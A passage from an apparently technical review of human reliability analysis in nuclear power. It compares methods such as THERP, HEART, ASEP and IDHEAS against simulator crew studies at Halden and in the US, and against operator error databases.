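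Each story has three probabilities: that the situation arises, that the crew adopts the unsuitable approach, and that it does not change course in time. If these are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the story contributes their product, 0.003, to the failure probability. The analyst adds up the contributions from all the stories and includes a small allowance for those that nobody has thought of.

Three Mile Island fits this form well, because the crew's actions followed from its training and from what the panel showed. But experts still choose the stories and estimate most of the probabilities, with help from EDF's observations of crews in simulators. The allowance for unimagined stories is openly based on judgment. It assigns a number to the part of the list that the critics said had no end, and no evidence can show whether that number is big enough.

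Outsiders have had trouble checking MERMOS. Reviewers for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015) had to rely on one colleague to read the detailed documents, which were in French. Bell and Holroyd reported in 2009 that MERMOS was the only prominent second-generation method in regular use, and apparently only at EDF. They also found that nobody had yet empirically validated the second-generation methods. Later studies compared several methods' predictions with how crews performed in simulators.

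### Whether to give up the numbers

Many critics of THERP accepted the idea of calculating probabilities but objected to how THERP does it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) took a similar position. It warned, for instance, that a method based only on time is unsuitable for investigating why crews fail.

Dougherty belongs with these reformers. Some practitioners had concluded that people "cannot be so quantified" and that HRA should become purely qualitative. Dougherty shared some of their concerns but thought it too early to abandon the numbers. He did warn that extrapolating from a harmless event to a possible accident was "an intellectual minefield".

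Hollnagel went further and declared *CREAM*, his own method and one of the best-known of the second generation, obsolete in 2012. His reasons, given on his web page about the method, were that it focused on how actions fail rather than how performance varies, singled out the human part of the system, and lent support to the concept of error, which he called "theoretically vacuous". He also dismissed talk of the reliability of cognitive processes, which *CREAM* was meant to assess, as an artifact of the PRA mindset.

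His position is useful for accident prevention. Asking why the operators at Three Mile Island thought the system was overfull leads to the misleading light, the training and the level gauge, all of which engineers can change, and a probability adds little to that. But the PRA still needs an HEP for the crew's branch, and Hollnagel's later method, FRAM, doesn't provide one. It describes how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause an accident.

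## How predictions compared with recorded errors and simulator crews

Researchers have tested HRA by comparing several analysts' estimates for the same task, comparing estimates with recorded error rates, and putting licensed crews through simulated accidents whose outcomes analysts had tried to predict. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Two analysts who both get 0.01 for a task may still share a mistake, though if one gets 0.01 and the other 0.0001, at least one of them is badly wrong. A method that works for routine maintenance may not work for a crew in an emergency, where a PRA has the fewest other sources of evidence.

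*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the earlier tests for the NRC to help design a large simulator study that had already begun.

### Fifteen teams and one German plant

The best-known test of agreement took place in the 1980s at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy. Fifteen teams from industry, power companies, regulators and research institutes analyzed work on the systems that supply water to the steam generators of a German reactor. All the teams received the same procedures, descriptions of the control panels and video of the tasks.

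The organizers began with routine testing and maintenance and let each team use its own methods and assumptions. The teams divided the work so differently, and focused on such different parts of it, that the organizers could hardly compare the results. For the second round, the organizers fixed the assumptions, chose two HFEs, and told every team to use THERP and SLIM, the method based on structured expert judgment. The estimates still differed widely.

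In the third round the organizers chose a single HFE, in which staff do not notice that part of a check valve has failed to close. They supplied the whole analysis except the probabilities. The estimates came closer together but still differed considerably. Some teams had used different THERP tables, and others had used different rows of the same table. According to Boring and colleagues, estimates in many cases differed by several orders of magnitude even after the organizers had removed the differences in modeling.

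THERP still produced the best agreement among analysts using the same method. Its results also agreed well with SLIM's, partly because some teams had calibrated SLIM with THERP values. Teams that broke the work into the smallest parts tended to overlook the most important errors, so a more detailed analysis was not necessarily a better one.

The other task was an emergency in which the plant lost its outside power. Without the right response, the water in the steam generators would fall to a critical level in 40 minutes. Many teams added a time-reliability model called HCR because the task required diagnosis. HCR's results varied even more than THERP's.

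The exercise's organizers compared the teams' point estimates without their uncertainty bounds, so some estimates that looked different may have had overlapping ranges. They also had no record of how often staff made these errors, so they could not tell which team was closest to the true rate.

### HEART and the recorded error rates

In the 1990s Barry Kirwan, a British HRA specialist, tested three methods widely used in the British nuclear industry: THERP, HEART and JHEDI. He compared their estimates with recorded error rates.

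HEART is much quicker than THERP. The analyst chooses the closest match from a short list of generic task types, each with a nominal HEP, and then picks the error-producing conditions that apply, such as a shortage of time. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, *M*, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect, *p*, is present. The multiplier for that condition is then

(*M* − 1) × *p* + 1.

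Suppose the task type has a nominal HEP of 0.003 and a shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11. An analyst who thinks 40% of the full effect is present gets a multiplier of 5 and an HEP of 0.015. One who thinks 80% is present gets a multiplier of 9 and an HEP of 0.027. If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies their effects together.

Kirwan recruited 30 experienced assessors, ten for each method, and gave them two days to estimate HEPs for 30 tasks from CORE-DATA, a database of human errors. The true rates came from observations in plants or simulators for 29 of the tasks and from an expert's estimate for the other.

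On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate, and no assessor scored below 60%. For about 23 of the 30 assessors, the estimates had a statistically significant correlation with the recorded rates. JHEDI gave the most conservative results, followed by HEART and then THERP.

These results are far better than those from Ispra, and they show that the methods contain information about which tasks are error-prone. But accuracy within a factor of ten is a generous standard. In the backup pump example, multiplying the crew's HEP by ten raises the core damage frequency about sevenfold. More than a quarter of the estimates in Kirwan's test were off by more than a factor of ten.

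The result also suggests that the error factors in THERP's tables are much too small. If the estimates were scattered lognormally around the true rates, with 72% of them within a factor of ten, only about 39% would be within a factor of three. The error factor would have to be about 33 to include 90% of them, but most of the error factors in Bell and Swain's example are 3. The comparison is rough because it pools three methods and a whole task can involve several table entries.

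The assessors were also poor judges of their own accuracy. Boring and colleagues report an overlap of only 23% between the assessors' perceived and actual accuracy. Overconfidence and underconfidence were equally common, so widening or narrowing all the assessors' bounds would not have corrected the estimates.

Kirwan's tasks mostly resembled maintenance. He left out tasks that require reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, and he did not test the diagnosis of accidents. Even within this range, the assessors had trouble with some kinds of tasks and errors, including diagnostic tasks in THERP, rule violations in HEART, and errors of commission in HEART and JHEDI. The validation therefore supports using the methods for pre-initiator errors in a PRA, but much less for a crew that has misunderstood its instruments.

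Two smaller tests had similar results. In one, Maguire used HEART to estimate aircrew error rates, and the estimates were within a factor of ten of the rates from a U.S. Army accident database. He had to estimate the number of opportunities for error from the number of flights per year, and to allow for unreported errors.

Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under 12 combinations of motivation, workload and amount of information. They failed to service a machine in time on 2.9% of occasions. SLIM predicted 3.7%, and THERP predicted 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the multiplier he chose. All three were good estimates of the average. But when the judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, their ranking correlated only 0.38 with the actual one. They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and information had larger effects. The judges were not HRA experts, and the participants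 had some incentive to keep a machine running too long, so not every failure was clearly an error. Still, the test illustrates that an estimate can be right on average without identifying the conditions that make failure more likely.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

Between 2007 and 2011, organizations from ten countries compared HRA predictions with the performance of real crews in simulated accidents. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the overall results in 2014 as *The International HRA Empirical Study*. It was the first major study of this kind in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant rather than a few of its systems.

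Fourteen crews of licensed operators from the same plant each went through four simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Thirteen HRA teams made 14 sets of predictions, with methods that included ASEP, SPAR-H, HEART, CREAM, ATHEANA, MERMOS and several variants of THERP. For each human failure event, a team had to give the human error probability, the most important performance shaping factors, and a description of how a crew might get into difficulty.

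The comparison was blind, so nobody could adjust the predictions or the crew results to match each other. The crews did not know which accidents to expect. The staff at Halden analyzed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and a separate group finished reviewing the predictions before it received any crew results.

Both kinds of accident involved the steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils the water around them. In the first, a tube breaks and reactor water leaks into the steam system. The crew has to find and isolate the leaking generator, cool the reactor, lower its pressure, and stop the emergency pumps. In the second, the generators lose their water supply and will soon be unable to remove heat. If the crew cannot restore the supply, it has to cool the reactor directly by pumping in cold water and releasing hot water and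 steam through relief valves, a procedure called bleed and feed.

Each accident had a base version and a harder one. In the harder tube rupture, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak failed. In the harder loss of water, two of the three generators had faulty level readings.

The organizers put a time limit on many of the actions, sometimes a stricter one than a PRA would use, so that they could tell clearly whether a crew had succeeded. A crew could therefore fail an action without endangering the core. The results for the tube rupture, from the hardest action to the easiest, were:

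| Action | Version | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking relief valve that the panel shows as closed | Harder | 7 of 7 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator | Harder | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | Harder | 2 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | Base | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator | Base | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | Base | 1 of 14 |
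| Cool the reactor | Harder | 0 of 14 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve that the panel shows as open | Harder | 0 of 7 |
| Stop the emergency pumps | Base | 0 of 14 |

The organizers considered three of these actions equally difficult: isolating the generator in the base version, and cooling the reactor in either version.

All the crews eventually isolated the ruptured generator in both versions. One crew exceeded the time limit in the base version, and half did in the harder version, which lacked the radiation readings. Most crews in the harder version never reached the point in their procedures that would have sent them to the tube rupture instructions. They worked out what had happened from other signs, mainly the rising water level in the ruptured generator.

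The comparison was even clearer for the relief valve. After the crews used it to lower the pressure, the valve stayed slightly open, and they had five minutes to order a second valve behind it closed. The panel showed the leaking valve as closed to seven crews, who all failed, and as open to the other seven, who all succeeded. The fault resembled the one at Three Mile Island, where a light misled the operators about a stuck relief valve. The simulator crews had better procedures, but five minutes was too short for them to notice that the panel was wrong, because clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the limit had passed.

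### An estimate of 0.025 for an action that every crew failed

One team used ASEP to estimate an HEP of 0.025 for the action with the misleading panel. If that estimate were correct and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven failing would be about six in a trillion.

The team had assumed that the crews would need no further diagnosis once they were following emergency procedures. It therefore estimated only the probability that they would carry out the steps wrongly, and its estimates hardly differed between the two versions of the relief valve. Another team, which combined ASEP with THERP, made the same assumption and estimated a 0.02 probability of failing to isolate the generator in the harder version, where half the crews failed.

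The mistake came partly from the analysts and partly from the method. ASEP lets analysts leave out diagnosis but gives little guidance on when to do so. When the first team included diagnosis in its analysis of the loss of water, it identified many more of the factors that affected the crews. ASEP's developer had described the method as generally conservative, and analysts have used it mainly for screening, where an estimate that is too low can hide an important error.

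Some other teams identified many of the factors that hurt the crews' performance but still gave a low HEP. The newer methods that describe how a failure could happen, such as ATHEANA and MERMOS, tended to produce richer accounts, which often matched what crews did. This supports the critics who wanted analysts to study the context. But the better accounts did not reliably lead to better probabilities, because an expert still had to turn each account into a number.

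### How far apart the teams were

The teams still disagreed, although the organizers had defined each HFE precisely and described the accidents in detail, which left much less room for disagreement than in the first round at Ispra. After the organizers removed the highest and lowest estimate for each HFE, the rest spanned up to about two orders of magnitude for the tube rupture, so one team might give 0.002 and another 0.2 for the same action. For the loss of water, the estimates spanned about one order of magnitude or slightly more.

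Removing an extreme is reasonable when it comes from a misunderstanding, as at least one did. But removing the extremes also makes the methods look more consistent than they would be in practice. A plant usually has one analysis of an action rather than 14, so its engineers can't tell whether theirs is an outlier.

No method's estimates were consistently high or low. The team that gave the highest HEP for one action could give one of the lowest for the next. If a method always overestimated by a factor of ten, analysts could correct for the error or use the method for screening. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that none of the methods seemed suitable for producing safe upper limits, and named SPAR-H and ASEP as examples. This matters because regulators often assume that simple methods are conservative.

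Some teams had the opposite problem of too little variation. Their HEPs for very easy and very difficult actions differed by less than a factor of ten, although failure rates in the simulator ranged from 0% to 100%. The organizers suspected that these teams had not checked whether their HEPs made sense relative to one another.

The crews also varied a great deal. In the harder tube rupture, they took between about two minutes and more than 16 to lower the pressure. They moved through the procedures at different speeds and by different routes, so the plant could be in a different condition for each crew when a later action began. Most HRA methods represent a typical crew. An HEP of 0.5 could mean that every crew has an even chance of failing, or that half the crews always succeed and half always fail. Both cases give the same average frequency in a PRA, but extra training for particular crews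 would solve the problem only in the second.

### Recovering after the first failure

The loss-of-water scenario tested how THERP treats dependence. Under the procedure, the crew had to start bleed and feed when two of the three steam generators were less than 12% full, or when the reactor's pressure rose too high. In the harder version, the faulty readings for two generators never fell below 12%. Because of simulator problems, the organizers could analyze only ten crews. All ten started bleed and feed before the generators ran dry in the base version, but seven did not in the harder version.

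Even the three successes were doubtful, and their number is a poor measure of how many crews understood the plant. In one crew, an operator noticed that the readings were wrong and persuaded the supervisor to act. The other two crews had let the pressure rise, which met the second criterion, so they started in time for a reason unrelated to the water level. A former shift supervisor rated every performance from 1 to 5, and gave the crew that had found the fault a 1 because it then waited too long.

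The organizers estimated that crews had 25 minutes between the steam generators running dry and core damage. All seven crews that had failed earlier started bleed and feed within that time, the quickest in four minutes and the slowest in 24. Most HRA teams had used a dependence model from THERP, in which a first failure makes a second more likely, and their HEPs for the later action were too high. With no failures in seven attempts, a 90% interval for the true HEP has an upper bound of about 0.23.

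The crews recovered because the situation changed. Once the generators were dry, the faulty readings were flat lines at different levels, which made the instrument failure much easier to see. Some crews had also been busy trying to restore the water supply, which became impossible when the organizers stopped the pump. The analysts had looked mainly at features that stayed the same, such as whether the same crew was using the same procedure.

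The experiment is good evidence against high dependence in this accident, but not against moderate dependence. Under high dependence, the HEP for the later action would be at least 0.5, and the chance of seven successes in a row would be less than 1%. Under moderate dependence, the HEP could be as low as one in seven, which would make the chance of seven successes about one in three. The experiment also involved just one pair of actions, in which new evidence was bound to appear. If the readings had stayed plausible, a crew that had misjudged the state of the plant might well have continued to do so.

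### How much ten or fourteen crews can show

The organizers calculated a 90% interval for the true HEP of each action from the number of crews that failed. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine the observations with a prior, a distribution that represents what was known beforehand. For the loss of water they chose Jeffreys' prior, which assumes very little. With this prior, the intervals are:

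| Crews that failed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 14 | 0.0001 | 0.13 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.0002 | 0.17 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.018 | 0.33 |
| 7 of 14 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

In an illustration, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives an upper bound of 0.16 on the human error probability for one failure in ten. This is probably a misprint, because it is lower than the bound of 0.17 for no failures in ten, and observing a failure cannot make a high error probability less plausible. Recalculating the bound for one failure gives 0.33.

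As the table shows, the study is a good test of predictions for hard actions but a poor one for easy actions. An estimate of 0.02 is clearly wrong if seven of ten crews fail, but if none of 14 fail, 0.0002 and 0.1 are both acceptable estimates, even though they differ by a factor of 500. Nearly all the predictions for the easier tube-rupture actions fell within their intervals, but this is weak evidence for them because almost any sensible estimate would have done the same.

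Most HEPs in a PRA are for actions that trained crews nearly always perform correctly. The study had far too few crews to show whether the HEP for such an action should be 0.01 or 0.0001, so the organizers gave more weight to whether the teams had identified the right difficulties than to whether their HEPs were accurate.

Many estimates were too low for the hardest actions, where the data were strongest. In a safety analysis, underestimating the chance of error is more dangerous than overestimating it. But most teams gave an HEP above 0.1 for starting bleed and feed with the faulty readings, so they at least identified that action as a serious problem.

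The simulator differed from a real plant in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Each crew had only three people, fewer than at their own plant, so one of the reactor operators also had to do the work of the absent operator who normally looks after the rest of the plant. They used computer screens instead of their usual panels. These differences probably made the hard actions harder. But the crews also knew that no real reactor was at risk, so they may have felt less stress. The failure rates are therefore good evidence about these crews in these conditions, which is what the analysts had been asked to predict, but weaker evidence about how often a crew would fail in a real accident.

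### Several teams for each method

The Halden study left open whether the methods or the people using them caused the disagreements, because only SPAR-H was used by two teams. A second study, on the training simulator of an American plant, was designed to separate these two causes. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) summarized its results.

Nine teams took part. ATHEANA, SPAR-H, ASEP and a method from the American power industry's research institute, EPRI, had two teams each. The ninth team used a hybrid. The analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers, none of which had been possible for the Halden study. Four crews of five operators then went through three accidents, and the organizers collected results for four actions:

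| Action | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the loss of two cooling supplies for equipment, including the seals of the main pumps | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| A later action after a loss of water and a tube rupture | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| An earlier action in the same accident | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Respond to a tube rupture with no complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

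For most actions, teams using the same method gave HEPs that differed by about an order of magnitude or less. SPAR-H was less consistent than ASEP, ATHEANA or the EPRI method, even though its fixed worksheet should leave less room for disagreement than ATHEANA's expert judgment. The worksheet fixes only the arithmetic, and analysts still have to choose the ratings.

Liao and colleagues traced much of the difference between teams to choices the analysts made. Analysts using the same method divided the task differently, estimated the available time differently, and disagreed about whether to give credit for recovery. When a method had no PSF for a problem they had noticed, some stretched the definition of another PSF to include it. In a method that uses a time-reliability curve, changing the time estimate by a few minutes could change an HEP greatly. Studying the accident in more detail usually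 gave analysts a better understanding of it, but not necessarily a more accurate HEP.

The closer agreement in the American study is encouraging and has several possible explanations. The analysts had better access to the plant, and they were predicting the behavior of American crews, whose habits most of them probably knew better. Some had also taken part in the Halden study, and most knew its results. Seeing earlier results may also have helped at Halden, where the ATHEANA team made mostly poor numerical predictions for the tube rupture, saw how the crews had performed, and then made very accurate predictions for the loss of water. Feedback may be what HRA most needs, but analysts at ordinary plants seldom get any because the accidents in a PRA hardly ever happen.

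Many teams again gave too low an HEP for the hardest action, which all four crews failed. All the teams recognized which action was easiest, but a couple gave it a much lower HEP than the rest. Liao and colleagues took this as a sign that HRA has no agreed baseline for a well-trained crew in good conditions. The crew data could not show which estimates were right, because even four successes in four attempts leave an upper bound of about 0.36 on the HEP, and this action had only three.

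### Getting the order right

The methods did best at ranking actions by difficulty. In the American study, most of them put the four actions in the correct order. The few exceptions mainly involved the two hardest actions, and they matter little because those actions' failure rates, four in four and three in four, are too close to distinguish with so few crews.

The Halden results were more mixed. Taken together, the teams' predictions put the four hardest tube-rupture actions in the same order of difficulty as the crews' results, and the teams correctly judged the harder version of the loss of water to be worse than the base version. But many individual teams got the order wrong, especially for the tube rupture. The dependence models also led many teams to rate the later attempt at bleed and feed as more likely to fail than the first, although the crews found it easier.

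The comparison with the crews is also partly subjective. Because several actions had the same number of failures, the organizers ranked the actions by near misses and visible difficulties as well as by failures. They agreed on the order without looking at the predictions. But experts watching a recording may notice the same kinds of difficulty that HRA experts look for in advance, which would make the predictions agree somewhat better with the organizers' ranking than with a ranking by true HEPs.

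A correct ranking is enough for many decisions. A plant that can improve only one procedure should choose the one for the action that crews are most likely to fail, whether its HEP is 0.3 or 0.7. A PRA also requires accurate HEPs, because it combines them with failure rates for pumps and valves. If every HEP were ten times too low, the ranking of human actions would still be correct, but the PRA would underestimate the accident frequency and overstate the equipment's share of it.

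## Later databases and the limits of measuring rare errors

If crews perform a task *n* times without an error, their HEP could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the true HEP is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound, which is the highest HEP that fits the record reasonably well, not a best estimate.

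| HEP to support | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 470 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The trials also have to take place under the relevant conditions. Getting 3,000 trials from the 14 crews at Halden would require each crew to go through the same accident more than 200 times. By the third time, the crew would recognize the accident, so later trials would no longer meet those conditions. The trials would not be independent either, because a crew with a bad habit would repeat it. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned*, warns anyone collecting data from training sessions that 14 successes in 14 attempts cannot distinguish an HEP of 0.01 from one of 0.00001.

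Researchers usually address this problem by pooling trials of similar tasks. Few crews have closed a particular valve in an emergency, but thousands have operated a control of some kind. Pooling increases *n*, but the resulting error rate is an average over all the conditions in the pool. At Halden, all seven crews with a misleading panel failed to shut off the leaking relief valve, and all seven with a correct panel succeeded. Pooling these crews gives a failure rate of 50%, which is wrong for both groups.

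### What the databases count

CORE-DATA, the British database that Kirwan used for his test in the 1990s, stores finished HEPs from several kinds of source. An HEP from plant records is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. If workers load radioactive material into flasks 20 times a week for 26 weeks a year, and use the wrong flask once in four years, the HEP is 1/2,080, or about 0.0005. An opportunity could be a loading in one record and a flight or a dial reading in another, and the original record-keepers decided what counted as an error, so an average rate for the whole database would mean little. Kirwan's test is also limited by its small sample of 30 tasks.

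The NRC's HERA, from the 2000s, is a collection of analyzed events. Analysts break each event into a timeline of smaller events and record what people did at each point, whether it helped, and which PSFs were present. They include successes as well as errors, but an event usually enters the collection because something went wrong. The share of failures in HERA is therefore not an HEP, and the collection is more useful for studying how errors develop than for estimating how often they occur.

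SACADA, another NRC database, takes its data from the regular training of licensed crews in simulators. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* explains that the NRC developed it with the company that runs the South Texas nuclear plant so that it would suit a plant's own training program. An opportunity is one crew performing one training objective, such as identifying the ruptured steam generator. The plant's staff rate the performance, and an unsatisfactory rating counts as an error. By March 2018 the database held 26,153 ratings, of which 209 (0.8%) were unsatisfactory. On average, only 12 crews had performed each objective, and even if all 12 succeed, the upper bound on the HEP is 22%.

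Korea's HuREX also uses simulator training, but HRA specialists score the sessions from video and computer logs. They divide each instruction in the procedure into one or more small tasks, such as reading a value or ordering someone to start a pump, and count each task as an opportunity for error. They first list every departure from the expected path through the procedure, then apply 17 rules to decide which ones harm safety (Jung 2018, *HuREX*). Only those count as errors, and they can include some routine violations.

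Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data*, reported results from 223 sessions in simulators of older Korean plants. Their counts add up to 148 errors in 10,804 opportunities, or 1.4%. Jung also describes 223 sessions but gives 141 errors and splits them differently between omissions and commissions, so the count seems to depend somewhat on how analysts classify what they see. The 1.4% is not comparable with SACADA's 0.8%, because one of SACADA's training objectives can cover several steps of a procedure.

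### One crew action, four estimates

*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses both databases to estimate the HEP for bleed and feed, the emergency cooling that crews had to start in one of the Halden accidents. Three groups had already analyzed the action with SACADA and got 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061.

Two of the groups divided the action into the same three parts and used the same database, but they differed in how broadly they pooled trials. Chang searched for trials in similar conditions and used expert judgment to decide which were similar enough. Nelson and colleagues used only trials whose recorded conditions matched exactly.

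| Part of the action | Similar conditions | Identical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that cooling is inadequate | 0.013 (2 errors in 155) | 0.0033 |
| Decide what to do | 0.0034 (4 errors in 1,169) | 0.053 |
| Carry it out | 0.0024 (1 error in 420) | 0.005 |
| Whole action | 0.019 | 0.061 |

The HEPs for the decision differ by a factor of about 16. The totals are closer only because the HEPs for noticing the problem differ in the opposite direction. An engineer would draw different conclusions from the two analyses about how to improve the plant, because crews mainly fail to notice the problem in one and mainly fail to decide in the other.

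There is not enough data for exact matching, though it sounds better in principle. SACADA's categories allow between 60,000 and three million combinations of conditions for each type of mental task. The database in this example had about 18,000 trials in all, so most combinations must have no trials.

The third group split the action into 11 parts, beginning much earlier in the accident, and pooled conditions whose estimated error rates overlapped statistically. Its total, 0.039, matches the HuREX result to two digits. This agreement only weakly supports either figure. The HuREX analysis was for a different type of reactor, with digital displays and less time to spare, where someone outside the control room has to switch on power to the valves. Its small tasks added up to 0.078, which the analysts halved because the procedure includes a later step in which the crew checks the result.

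The factor of one half came from a rule for dependence rather than a measurement. Kim and colleagues had data only on how often crews caught errors by checking themselves or one another, and the probability of missing an error was 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the task. For other kinds of recovery, they used the rule to set this probability at 0.5 for a check in the procedure, 0.14 for a recheck once the plant is stable, and 0.05 for a new shift. THERP's formulas give these values for high, moderate and low dependence when the second HEP is close to zero.

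All four estimates are compatible with the base version of the Halden accident, in which none of ten crews failed to start bleed and feed in time. In the version with faulty water level readings, seven of ten failed. An analyst who took 0.04 from a database without considering whether the instruments were working would greatly underestimate the chance of failure in that version.

### When there are no errors to count

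A task with no recorded errors still needs an HEP greater than zero. Nelson and colleagues used a Bayesian formula:

HEP = (prior HEP × weight + errors) / (weight + trials)

The approach sets both the prior human error probability (HEP) and its weight at 0.001 for every combination of conditions, so that the data dominate. The weight is the number of imaginary trials that the prior is worth. The NRC's training material on the approach gives an example of one failure in 12 trials, which produces an HEP of 0.083. It also says that an HEP with no failures "will become small". With these settings, 12 trials without a failure produce an HEP of 0.00000008, although an HEP of 0.2 would also fit that record. A condition with no trials keeps its prior of 0.001, so an analyst would rate crews there as more than 10,000 times as likely to fail as crews in a condition with 12 successes in 12 trials.

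A heavier prior avoids this. With a weight of 100, the HEP would be 0.0009 after no failures in 12 trials and 0.01 after one. But the estimate then depends mostly on the prior, which somebody has to choose. Bayesian updating is a sound way to combine old estimates with new counts, but 12 trials still provide much less information than 3,000.

The Korean researchers used a simpler rule in 2016. When a task had no errors, they estimated its HEP as 1/(3*n), one ninth of the upper bound. Crews made no errors in 2,289 trials of reading an indicator that shows one of a few states, so the rule gives 0.00015 for misreading it. They also made no errors in 20 trials of comparing a reading with a graph, and the rule gives 0.017. That is higher than the 0.013 for comparing two readings, where crews made five errors in 395 trials. The graph task has the higher estimate only because crews did it less often.

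Having few recorded errors also makes it hard to measure how conditions affect error rates. In one of Kim and colleagues' statistical models, having more than one accident in progress multiplied the odds of a comparison error by 1.5 billion. Results like this appear when all the recorded errors fall under one condition. The researchers recognized the problem and interpreted only the models for tasks with at least eight errors.

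### Measured rates beside THERP's

The 2016 results are detailed enough to compare with THERP's tables. The 90% intervals below are calculated from the counts and assume that the trials were independent.

| Error in the simulator | Count | Rate | Interval | THERP's nominal HEP for a similar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step of the procedure | 3 of 627 | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.012 | 0.01 |
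| Supervisor not ordering an action that the procedure requires | 52 of 845 | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Misreading a single value | 1 of 122 | 0.008 | 0.0004 to 0.04 | 0.003 for an analog meter |
| Using the wrong control or turning it the wrong way | 2 of 655 | 0.003 | 0.0005 to 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.003 for choosing the wrong switch |

THERP does well here, considering that Swain and Guttmann extrapolated most of its values from other kinds of work. Three of its four values fall within the intervals, although the intervals are wide. The exception is the value for the supervisor's omissions, which were six times as frequent as the nominal HEP. Because the sessions simulated emergencies and other abnormal events, an analyst might double the nominal HEP to 0.02 to account for stress, but that would still be too low.

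The comparison with THERP depends on which observed error is matched to its estimate. A supervisor can omit part of a written procedure by overlooking one order within a step or by skipping the whole step, and one of these errors was about 13 times as common as the other. THERP's probability of 0.01 lies between the two observed rates.

The 0.06 is also an average over very different conditions. In the fitted model, the odds of omitting an order were about 39 times higher for steps the crew had to keep performing while it moved on to others. They were about 25 times lower when the accident was part of the crew's current training program. These factors are rough, because the model estimates the effects of several conditions from only 52 errors. But they suggest that the choice of conditions matters more than the difference between 0.01 and 0.06.

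### How IDHEAS turns studies into an HEP

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single HRA method or guidance on when to use each method. The staff responded with IDHEAS, a family of methods intended to reduce differences between analysts' results and make better use of data. It is based on a model of how people think at work, which Xing and Chang (2018) describe in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*.

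Each of the model's five functions, such as detection or understanding, has several stages, and each stage can fail in particular ways. For example, a crew can fail to understand the plant because it stops collecting information too early or dismisses an important reading. The model links these failures to conditions that make them more likely, such as conflicting readings from two instruments. The analyst of a crew action identifies the tasks that must succeed, the ways each could fail, and the conditions that apply.

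The numbers come from a separate collection, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra assembled from plant and simulator records, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. They sorted the data into 27 tables. Three give base HEPs according to how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Another 17 cover the effects of other conditions, such as noise and fatigue. The rest cover topics such as the lowest HEPs found, the time people need, dependence and recovery.

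Because the tables use general categories, a laboratory study can inform an estimate for a reactor. Suppose people in an experiment make errors 2% of the time when left alone and 6% of the time when interrupted, which gives interruption a weight of 3. That ratio may apply to a trained operator even if the rates themselves do not. This assumes less than AIR did in the 1960s, when it multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008 to get operational ones. The ratio could still be wrong for operators, who may be used to interruptions that would distract a student.

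IDHEAS-ECA, the version for analyzing events and plant conditions, calculates the probability of each kind of mental failure as

base HEP × (1 + the sum of (weight − 1) over the conditions).

With a base HEP of 0.002 and weights of 3 and 5, the result is 0.002 × 7, or 0.014. Multiplying the weights would give 0.03. The analyst can reduce the result to account for recovery, then combines it with the results for the other possible failures to get *Pc*, the probability of failing for reasons other than time. A separate term, *Pt*, is the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. The overall HEP is 1 − (1 − *Pc*)(1 − *Pt*). If *Pc* is 0.014 and *Pt* is 0.02, the overall HEP is about 0.034.

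Many of the underlying error rates and response times are measurements, but the NRC's staff had to use judgment to turn them into the tables. They decided which category each study belonged to, separated the effects of conditions that occurred together, and checked whether the resulting HEPs were reasonable. An analyst using the tables then judges which tasks are critical, which failures could happen, how bad the conditions are, and often how long the crew will take. Analysts at Halden and in the American study disagreed about these things, and better tables will not settle their disagreements.

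Outside testing of IDHEAS has been limited. In *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Ujita applied an IDHEAS method, THERP and an EPRI method to two crew actions, one from each main type of Japanese reactor. The three methods gave different HEPs for both actions, so the choice of method still affects the estimate, but the comparison does not show which method was right. In 2021 the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* listed validation of the model for calculating HEPs among the areas that needed further research, along with errors of commission and dependence.

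### Digital control rooms and the use of AI

Most of the older data came from control rooms with dials and switches, but newer plants use computer screens, which may also show the procedures. In early results from short tests at Halden, Bye found that digital displays did not increase error rates and sometimes made comparisons and calculations easier. The type of mental task mattered as much as the type of display.

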